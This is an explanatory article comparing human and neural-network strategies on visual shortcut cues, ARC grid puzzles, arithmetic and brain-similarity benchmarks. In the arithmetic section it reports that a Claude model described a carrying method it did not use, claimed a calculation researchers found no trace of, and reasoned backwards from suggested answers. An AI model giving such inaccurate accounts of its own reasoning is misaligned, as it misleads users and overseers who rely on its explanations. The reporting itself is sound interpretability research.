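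Replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters that respond to edges, as cells in the early visual cortex do, made the network much less dependent on the pixel. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to about 70%, compared with about 95% for the standard network. Some of that loss may have come from removing colour and using a narrow range of filters.

### The same lesson for people and networks

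Comparing people with networks requires a cue that people can see. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used made-up figures of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five bars. Each of the five categories had its own overall shape and a second cue. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

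In each experiment, 25 participants saw 300 training pictures for one second each and learned the right answer after every response. Test pictures then separated the two cues. Some had the shape of one category and the planted cue of another, some had only the shape, and some had the planted cue but no consistent shape. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

At first, shape and the planted cue were equally reliable. In the three experiments with patch, bar and size cues, participants classified new pictures well when the shape was present, but scored only 20% to 24% with the planted cue alone. They had learned the shape and, on average, nothing about the cue. ResNet-50 learned something about shape in these experiments but favoured the planted cue when the two conflicted.

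The researchers then made shape less reliable. Every training picture still contained the planted cue, but only 80% had a shape that indicated the category. ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on the planted cue, while people still went by shape and scored between 18% and 24% when tested on the cue alone. Someone who uses only shape can expect to get at most 84% of the training pictures right, by recognizing the 80% with an informative shape and guessing a fifth of the rest correctly, whereas the planted cue is enough to get them all right.

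People did use the colour of the whole figure. When colour was as reliable as shape, 13 of the 25 participants relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more reliable, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. Hardly anyone learned both, although an ideal learner would have. People, like networks, may stop learning once they have found one cue that works. Similarly, animals that have learned that a light predicts food may fail to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well.

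Shape may have distracted people from the other cues. To check, Malhotra and colleagues removed all consistent shapes from the training pictures and tested ten new people on each cue. They also told other groups which cue to look for, showed them examples, and gave them three seconds per picture and a chance at a larger bonus. The table shows accuracy on new pictures.

| Planted cue | People | People told about the cue | ResNet-50 |
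|---|---|---|---|
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% | Chance | High |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% | Chance | High |
| Average patch size | 52.4% | Above chance | High |
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% | Not tested | High |

The participants could see the patches. In a pilot study, people who had seen a marked patch could click on the same position in another picture, typically missing its centre by only a quarter of the patch's width. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the participants were held back by limits on memory, which CNNs do not have. To learn the bar cue, for example, a person might have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with those from earlier pictures of the same category.

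People also had less training than the network. They saw a few hundred pictures, while the network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to a more reliable cue, such as patch size, after much more practice. That might reduce the difference in what people and networks eventually learn, but it would not explain why, from the first tests, the network favoured the planted cue and people favoured shape.

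People may have started with shape because they had spent their lives recognising objects by it, so the researchers also tested a ResNet-50 that had been given a strong shape bias by training on stylized pictures. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but switched to the planted cue when that became more reliable, even when the researchers trained only the last of its 50 layers. Its earlier preference for shape did not limit what it learned next the way people's did.

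## Do language and reasoning models reach human scores by other routes?

Some language and reasoning models do reach human scores by other routes, at least part of the time. On a set of 480 grid puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. That comparison relies on what the solvers wrote about their own methods. Researchers have also looked at how language models do simple sums internally, and in one case the method they found differed from the one the model described when asked.

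### Grid puzzles with a stated rule

The puzzles follow a format that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles around ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple spatial relations. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. In 2024, an early version of it scored up to 88% on one set of ARC puzzles. People had averaged 64% on another, somewhat easier set.

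In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores reflect reasoning with the intended ideas. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection with 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each solver had one attempt at the new grid and wrote down the rule. People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models received them either as pictures or as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

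With digits and without running code, o3 scored 77.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. When it could also run Python code, o3 scored 75.6%. People scored 73%.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses the idea, and a wrong rule does not fit the demonstrations. The table covers only correct grids from the runs with digits and Python.

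| Rule given with a correct grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Wrong | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Missing or too unclear to judge | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

### Sorting shapes by colour code

In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. One person described the rule in almost those words. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for the colour, and remove the first two.

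For example, in a simplified version, there are three shapes of equal size, and blue is 1, red is 2 and green is 3.

| | Top | Middle | Bottom | Intended rule keeps | Colour-code rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Blue (1) | Green (3) | Red (2) | Green | Green |
| New grid | Green (3) | Blue (1) | Red (2) | Blue | Green |

Both rules fit the demonstration, but they give different answers for the new grid. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fitted all the demonstrations, but its final grid was wrong. The digits were only labels for the colours, so renumbering the colours would change the answer under Gemini's rule without changing the picture. Someone who sees only the picture could not follow this rule.

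Other unintended rules did produce the right grid. In a puzzle about the middle colour of a strip, Claude's rule was to list the numbers that occurred least often and return the second smallest. In another puzzle, with overlapping shapes, Claude found the bottom shape by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This makes some sense because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and an upper shape were full of holes.

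Such rules are shortcuts, and they were much less reliable than the intended ones. Going by the percentages Beger and colleagues report, o3 gave an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 puzzles and got about 264 of those grids right (96%). It gave an unintended rule for about 137 and got about 76 right (55%). A score based only on the final grids gives full credit for those 76 grids.

### Right rule, wrong grid

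When the models received pictures instead of digits, their scores fell sharply, but their ability to state the intended rule declined less. The next table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. All the runs allowed Python. The intended-rule figures for digits combine the published results for correct and incorrect grids.

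| | Digits: right grid | Digits: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of the failures came from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong, placing objects slightly off, or confusing colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Gemini scored only 5.8% but described the right idea in almost a quarter of the puzzles, so its score understates how often it understood them.

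Accuracy with digits exaggerates the ability of two of the three models. It exceeds the rate at which o3 and Gemini found the intended rule by 18 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Claude's accuracy does not exaggerate its ability, even if correct grids in the wrong format are accepted. Accepting them raises its accuracy to 59.2%, which is still close to the 57.5% rate at which it found the intended rule.

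### How far to trust the comparison

People and models did not see the same thing. A person given rows of digits, as the models were, might also look for patterns in the numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point but reply that they are disputing other researchers' use of scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike reasoning. Their results do count against that inference, but they are weaker evidence about how people and models would differ if both had the same information.

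The 7% figure for humans may be too low because some of their rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since only 8.9% of the human rules that the researchers could judge were unintended or wrong, but the true gap could still be noticeably smaller than 20 points. The original experiment also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong, so there is no human version of the second table.

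A solver may also state a rule that it did not use. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule described the grid it had produced, even when the grid was wrong. It did in more than 90% of cases, so the explanations were rarely unrelated to the answers. This does not show that the rule produced the grid, because a model could reach an answer in another way and then write a rule that fits it.

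The rules also varied from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Gemini might therefore have given the intended rule instead of the colour-code rule on another run.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have overtaken all three of these. Beger and colleagues tested one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, in a small follow-up that did not depend on stated rules. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which changes only the labels in each puzzle. Averaged over two runs, accuracy on the public ARC puzzles fell from 79% to 65%. On a harder successor set, it fell from 23% to 15%.

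The model's success therefore depended partly on labels that should not matter. The test does not show whether the model used the order of the numbers, as Gemini did, or had much more practice with grids of digits during training.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, a model had to produce the usual grid and pass five further tests of the same rule. It had to write the rule as a computer program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work backwards from a transformed grid to a possible original. Each test took place in a new conversation.

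| | Usual grid | All five further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi scored lowest on the usual task but did about as well as Claude on the five tests. Gemini scored almost the same as Claude on the usual task but about 21 points higher on the five tests.

The size of the drop is less informative, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. Five different tests exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, while five repeats of a single test did so 20.2% of the time. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared even if the same test had been repeated.

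The paper also reports that models often contradict a rule that they have written correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases. A low figure is expected here, because a correct program gives correct results and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with them. These cases do show that a model can write a correct program for a rule and then fail to follow the rule in another conversation. People also make mistakes with rules they can state, but no one has given them the five tests, so it is unclear how unusual the models' failures are.

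No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles the team made by hand. The models had probably trained on many of the 400 public puzzles, which may explain part of the difference, but the team also considered the new puzzles harder.

### Do models form general ideas?

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found that models' internal activity has much in common across puzzles that look very different. We would not expect this if models solved each puzzle with a trick specific to that puzzle. The researchers wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. They used models that anyone can download, so that others could reproduce the results.

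They recorded the activity just after a model had read the third demonstration, and compared pairs of puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, with pairs that did not. In Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested, puzzles with the same operation had more similar activity than puzzles with different operations in up to 73.4% of comparisons (chance is 50%). At the same layer, the figure was 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept and 57.7% for puzzles that used the same way of selecting which objects to change.

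Because puzzles with the same operation might look alike, the researchers also compared only puzzles with similar layouts, colours and amounts of change, and the 73.4% fell to 71.6%. A measure based on visual features alone reached about 60%. So the model seems to represent operations such as "remove" in a way that carries over between very different puzzles, which is evidence against it relying only on tricks.

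This may be compatible with the colour-code rule, because Gemini's rule and the intended rule both remove two objects and differ only in how they choose them. A model could represent removal in general and still use an arbitrary label to choose what to remove. The internal groupings also reflected selection less than any other property. But the two studies used different models, so this is only a possible explanation.

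Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational, because they did not change the internal activity to see whether the answers changed. A small network that they trained from scratch on these puzzles grouped them by operation even more clearly, at 86.2%, but solved only 17.6% of the test grids, so clear internal groupings are evidently not enough to solve the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%, so it often had a rule that worked on some grids and failed on others.

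### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is easier to study than grid puzzles because the possible methods are well known. A model that answers 226 − 68 correctly might have memorised the answer or followed something like the schoolbook method, working from right to left and borrowing where necessary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found neither method in four open models, including Llama 3 8B.

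They first located the parts of the model that affect its answers. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one part with its activity during another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this shifted the answer. The later half of the network mostly determined the answer. About 200 units in each of those 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of the model's success.

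The researchers then checked which arithmetic problems activated each unit. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the score of every answer in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the numbers had some other simple property. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to simple patterns like these, which they call heuristics.

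Several heuristics together can find an answer that none of them could find alone. Suppose that, besides the unit for 150 to 180, a second unit boosts answers that end in 8 and a third boosts answers between 140 and 165. Each boosts many numbers, but 158 is the only one that all three boost, so it has the highest total.

To test whether the model depends on these units, the researchers switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, while accuracy on other sums generally fell less. Several types of unit support each answer, so switching off one type often did not change it. When they switched off units of several types that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other units.

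The method also explains some mistakes. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got a sum right, though there were no fewer of them. Another number can get more support than the right answer without any one step going wrong, whereas a mistake in the schoolbook method happens at a particular step.

These models are old and fairly small by current standards, and they had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They also read a number such as 226 as a single token, or unit of text, rather than three digits, which makes a digit-by-digit method difficult. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Small networks of this kind can learn to carry when trained only on addition, so their design doesn't rule it out.

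Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a rival account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. Neither account resembles adding in columns and carrying, and the two may partly describe the same thing, since a unit that responds to one angle on the helix could look like a heuristic for numbers with a particular last digit.

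### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers traced how groups of internal features influenced one another as the model answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths.

One path estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got around 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. It contained a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which led to an answer ending in 5. If the estimate is accurate to within about five, 95 is the only number that fits both.

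The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which can be worked out by addition because volume numbers rise by one a year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature therefore affected the answer, and the model had learned a piece of addition general enough to use in new settings.

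The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the trace. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, this is probably because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without such a guide.

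The tracing method may introduce errors, and even for a short question it captures only part of what happens inside the model, so it could have missed a carrying process. But the two paths are enough to produce the answer, and the model's explanation mentions neither.

The schoolbook explanation gives 95, so it would pass the check that Beger and colleagues used on the grid puzzles, which was whether a rule fits the answer. A model might likewise solve a puzzle using a strange numerical pattern and then describe its method as a person would. The opposite error seems less likely. Few human explanations sort shapes by colour code, so a model has little reason to write such a rule unless it reflects something about how the model solved the puzzle. The 27% could therefore be too low, although nobody has traced a model as it solved these puzzles.

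A model's written working can be more trustworthy than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model reads its earlier steps as it continues. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal features for the step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When the question included a suggested answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer, writing steps that would lead to it.

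### Mistakes in long sums

The mistakes models make in longer sums also give some idea of their methods. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5, all models from 2025.

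The first kind is a carrying error in a borderline case. In 27 + 42, the last digits add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry, but a model might carry anyway and start its answer with 7 instead of 6. In 27 + 43, they add up to 10, and it might fail to carry. A child could make the same mistakes. But a model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to determine whether to carry before it writes the last digit. If it does so by estimating, we would expect it to fail when the last digits add up to 9 or 10.

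The second kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. People do this too when they write columns untidily, but Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places. Bie and colleagues link such errors to the way models split long numbers into groups of digits. Some models were also better at certain longer sums than at shorter ones, which would be odd for someone using the schoolbook method.

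### How people do it

The schoolbook method is a poor standard for how people add in their heads. Many would treat 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 and then subtract 1. Like Claude, most adults know that 6 and 9 make 15 without working it out, and they may check an answer by its size or last digit. The parts of Claude's method are therefore more like human mental arithmetic than they first seem. The clearest difference is that a person who rounds up to 60 gets an exact result and then corrects it by an exact amount, whereas Claude combined a rough estimate with a separate last digit.

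People's explanations are not fully reliable either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Someone who explains a sum by saying "I carried the one" could also be repeating what they learned at school.

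But there is independent evidence that people often do carry. They take longer and make more mistakes on sums that require it, as we would expect if carrying were an extra step. People are also more likely to be right when they report a series of deliberate steps, such as rounding up and then subtracting 1, than when they explain why they preferred one pair of stockings. They have much less insight into how 15 comes to mind when they see 6 + 9.

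## Do networks grow more like people as they get better at the task?

Networks do grow more like people as they get better at the task, but only up to a point. In early comparisons, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey brain, which is some of the best evidence for the convergence argument. In three later comparisons, the trend reversed among the most accurate networks. They predicted neural activity worse than some less accurate networks did, and they were sensitive to different parts of a picture from those that people mark as important. It is still unclear how much of the reversal comes from the networks and how much from the tests.

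### Predicting neurons in the monkey brain

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys while the monkeys looked at pictures of objects. IT is the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects, and people have a similar pathway. The objects came from eight categories, such as faces, boats and chairs, and appeared at many sizes, positions and angles. The backgrounds were unrelated to the objects, so they gave no clue to the category.

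No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers used a linear fit. For each site, a program looked for weights that made

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

as close as possible to the recorded response on some of the pictures, where u₁ is the activity of the network's first unit, u₂ that of the second, and so on. It then used the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining pictures. The score is the share of the explainable variance that the network predicts, which leaves out random noise in the recordings.

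The researchers tested thousands of small CNNs. Among networks with randomly chosen settings, accuracy at recognising objects correlated at 0.55 with how well the networks predicted neurons' responses. Among networks that a program had tuned for accuracy, the correlation was 0.78. The best of these predicted the responses as well as networks tuned directly to predict them.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and tuned it to recognise a separate set of objects, without using any recordings from neurons. It matched human accuracy and predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

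The network's accuracy alone does not explain how well it predicted IT neurons. If these neurons simply responded to categories, any system that got the categories right would predict them. The researchers tested this by calculating how well an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of the labels would do. It predicted the neurons better than chance but much less well than the network, so the network's layered design must also have contributed.

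### The contravariance principle

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) give a reason why a network that was never trained on brain data should resemble a brain. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. The harder task has fewer solutions, so two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle because the number of solutions falls as difficulty rises.

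Their example of an easy task is telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, which a network could do by counting dark pixels or checking one corner of the picture. Far fewer methods can sort real photographs into 1,000 classes. Similarly, in the experiment with monkeys, even simple models of early vision came close to human accuracy when the objects always had the same size, position and angle, but all the simple models fell far short when these varied widely.

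Cao and Yamins add an argument from the philosophy of science. It would be almost a miracle for a theory that had nothing to do with the truth to make a difficult prediction correctly. Likewise, they argue, a network is unlikely to predict complicated neural responses to new pictures unless it shares something important with the brain.

The principle has a gap, because a small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. Most programs cannot sort every possible list of numbers, but Quicksort and Mergesort both can, by different methods. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has only one solution. They also accept that a brain may have its present form through an accident of evolution, in which case we would have no reason to expect a network to share it.

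Yamins and Nayebi put a number on how much the task constrains a network. Suppose the activity of two networks matches, up to a linear re-mixing of the units, at one layer and the next. Under some further conditions, the share of individual units in the first of these layers that must also match is at least

m ÷ d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of this kind must use there to solve the task. If a task needs 600 units and the layer has 768, at least 78% must match. If the layer has 3,072 units, the guarantee falls to about 20%.

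Nobody knows m for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that it is often a sizeable share of d, because models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that they use the extra units. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. Cao and Yamins expected the comparison with brains to work best when a network is just large enough for its task. Many of today's networks are much larger than those of 2014, so this condition may no longer hold.

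### Are large models becoming alike?

A broader version of the convergence argument applies even to systems trained on different tasks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models trained on pictures and models trained on text come to represent the world in similar ways. They report that as both kinds of model grow, they agree more on which items are close together and which are far apart. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical description of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. If so, a brain that learned from the same world might have arrived at something similar.

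*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from the way researchers measured it. The study compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures paired with text. Larger models have more units per layer, which raises some similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a larger model has more chances of a good match by luck.

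To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own texts, and recalculated the best match many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded became the new zero:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.20. Anything below the threshold counts as 0.

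The table shows how strongly each kind of similarity rose with the ability of the language model, as a correlation.

| Measure of similarity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (overall pattern of similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotating one set of points onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 1%. After correction, better models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues also conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that whether models converge depends on the standard of similarity.

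Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models were alike because they shared an architecture, and training reduced that similarity. The trained models also agreed less in their reasoning than in how they represented their inputs.

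*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without approaching reality. That weaker claim might be enough for the comparison with people. But, as with shared errors, the structures may be similar only because the models learned from similar material.

### Past 70% accuracy

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used newer networks to repeat the comparison between accuracy and similarity to the brain. They started with results from the Brain-Score benchmark, which simplifies each layer's activity, fits it linearly to the IT recordings, and reports the layer that predicts them best.

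Networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where the best of them explained about half of the variance in those responses. Among more accurate networks, prediction got worse.

The trend line follows only the network that best predicts the visual cortex at each level of classification accuracy. The network at the peak came from a project to improve those predictions, while the people who build the most accurate classifiers usually don't have that aim. The peak may therefore partly reflect how much effort people put into matching the brain.

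A second comparison largely avoids this problem because it used hundreds of ordinary classifiers from a public library. The neural recordings came from monkeys looking at different parts of photographs, so the researchers could map where in a photograph each neuron responded. They measured the networks' accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several objects per photograph. Five people had labelled most of the same photographs in an experiment that took a year.

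Of these networks, 111 were within the range of human accuracy and 4 were above it. As accuracy increased, the networks again got better at predicting neurons and then worse, this time after TResNet, a version of ResNet designed to run quickly. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also found that, among the less accurate networks, prediction improved with accuracy and the amount of training data. Nothing they examined, including size, architecture and training data, explained the differences in prediction among the more accurate networks.

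Unlike error consistency, this measure does not automatically fall when a network makes very few errors. A network could name every object correctly and still predict the neurons' responses well.

### A game about important pixels

The third comparison concerns which parts of a picture matter. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game described in detail in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022). A player sees a photograph and marks the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network, VGG-16, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The share of players who marked each pixel is used to map the importance of different parts of the picture, and the game produced such maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. People mostly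 marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

For a network, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter its answer. They ranked the pixels in the network's map and the players' map, and measured the correlation between the rankings. Because people differ from one another, they divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two groups of players. A correlation of 0.25 therefore counts as about 38% agreement.

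That was DenseNet-121's score, the highest among the 84 networks tested with ordinary training. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, at 85.8%, but scored only 22% on this measure, the same as a BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 63% accuracy. Even a single average of all the human maps, which mainly marks the centre of the picture, agreed with people's maps better than half of the networks did.

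Agreement also fell as accuracy rose in an older version of the game played by two people, so VGG-16's role in ClickMe does not explain the result. In the later comparison by Linsley and colleagues, the turning point was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

The network maps show which pixels would change the answer if altered slightly, so they partly reflect non-robust features, which adversarially trained networks use less. Some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and humanlike maps may therefore be a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The human maps also measure something different, since players chose what they thought would help someone else recognise the object.

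Fel and colleagues therefore tested how people and networks use the marked parts. They showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels were shown. More accurate networks were again less like people.

However, before any special training, the network most like people on this test was the BagNet, which cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. A network can evidently do well on this measure while lacking an ability central to human vision.

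### Other tests and other measures

The decline also depends on which brains and pictures researchers use. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a recent family of models trained on a very large collection of unlabeled videos, matched the scans best overall, so newer and larger models are not always worse at matching brains. But the study did not relate the match to ImageNet accuracy, and scans record the combined activity of many neurons, so it does not directly contradict the results from monkeys.

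It also gives a reason to doubt the linear fit. Models with very different designs, training data and goals had almost the same scores. In most brain regions, the best models predicted a person's activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so a better model could hardly have stood out on this measure. The program can give the model's units any weights, so it can often predict the activity well from quite different sets of units.

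Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test. For each brain region in one person, they listed how closely its activity resembled that of every region in another person. These lists were very similar from one pair of people to the next. A model that resembles a region should produce the same list, but some top-ranked models did not. This result weakens the early evidence for convergence as well as the evidence for the reversal, because both relied on linear fits.

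A network can also predict activity in a brain region without following the brain's order of stages. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of four visual areas and reported that such networks can learn representations that do not build on one another from area to area.

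Other common measures give only partly similar results. According to Yamins and Nayebi, a study by Soni and colleagues found correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 among three ways of scoring how well models match the brain. Yamins and Nayebi think irrelevant differences, such as duplicate units, could explain the disagreement. If so, correcting for them should make the measures agree, but researchers have not yet tested this on the current benchmarks.

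A different objection is that part of a network may match the brain even if much of it does not. In 2025, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for patterns of activity that recur in networks with different designs and training. These shared patterns also matched human brain scans best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

This supports a limited form of convergence and could also be compatible with the decline on Brain-Score. If an accurate network adds many patterns of its own, the shared patterns may make up a smaller part of its activity and have less influence on the simplified version of that activity that Brain-Score uses. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

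### Training networks towards human judgements

A network can become more like people without becoming less accurate. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to name objects and, at the same time, to make their importance maps more like people's, a method they call harmonization. Training penalised differences between the network's map and the human map at several levels of detail, so a network could not succeed by matching only the rough position of the object.

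A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. The other three networks also became more humanlike and more accurate, though one gained very little accuracy. Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from the training schedule. The researchers checked that the schedule alone gave the usual accuracy for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they do not report the same check for the transformer.

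The networks were trained to match the maps, so their higher agreement is unsurprising. Tests outside the training give better evidence. In the 550-millisecond task, the networks' accuracy rose in a way closer to people's, especially for the transformer. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also predict IT neurons better and respond to adversarial changes in a more humanlike way.

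In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used human similarity judgements instead. They trained one model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used it to adjust other vision models. The adjusted models matched people better on a range of similarity judgements, including a new set collected for the study. They also performed better on pictures that differed from their training examples.

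These results are a problem for the convergence argument. The harmonized transformer and the ordinary one have the same design and both classify ImageNet photographs well, yet their maps are very different. So there are at least two ways to classify ImageNet photographs well, and ordinary training does not reliably produce the more humanlike one.

### A hard task, and the same task

This is consistent with the contravariance principle if ImageNet is not hard enough in the relevant way. Local patches are enough to classify most of its photographs, so adding more classes might not help much if each new class also had its own telltale patches. A harder task would have to make solutions that rely on local patches fail, as the visual anagrams do.

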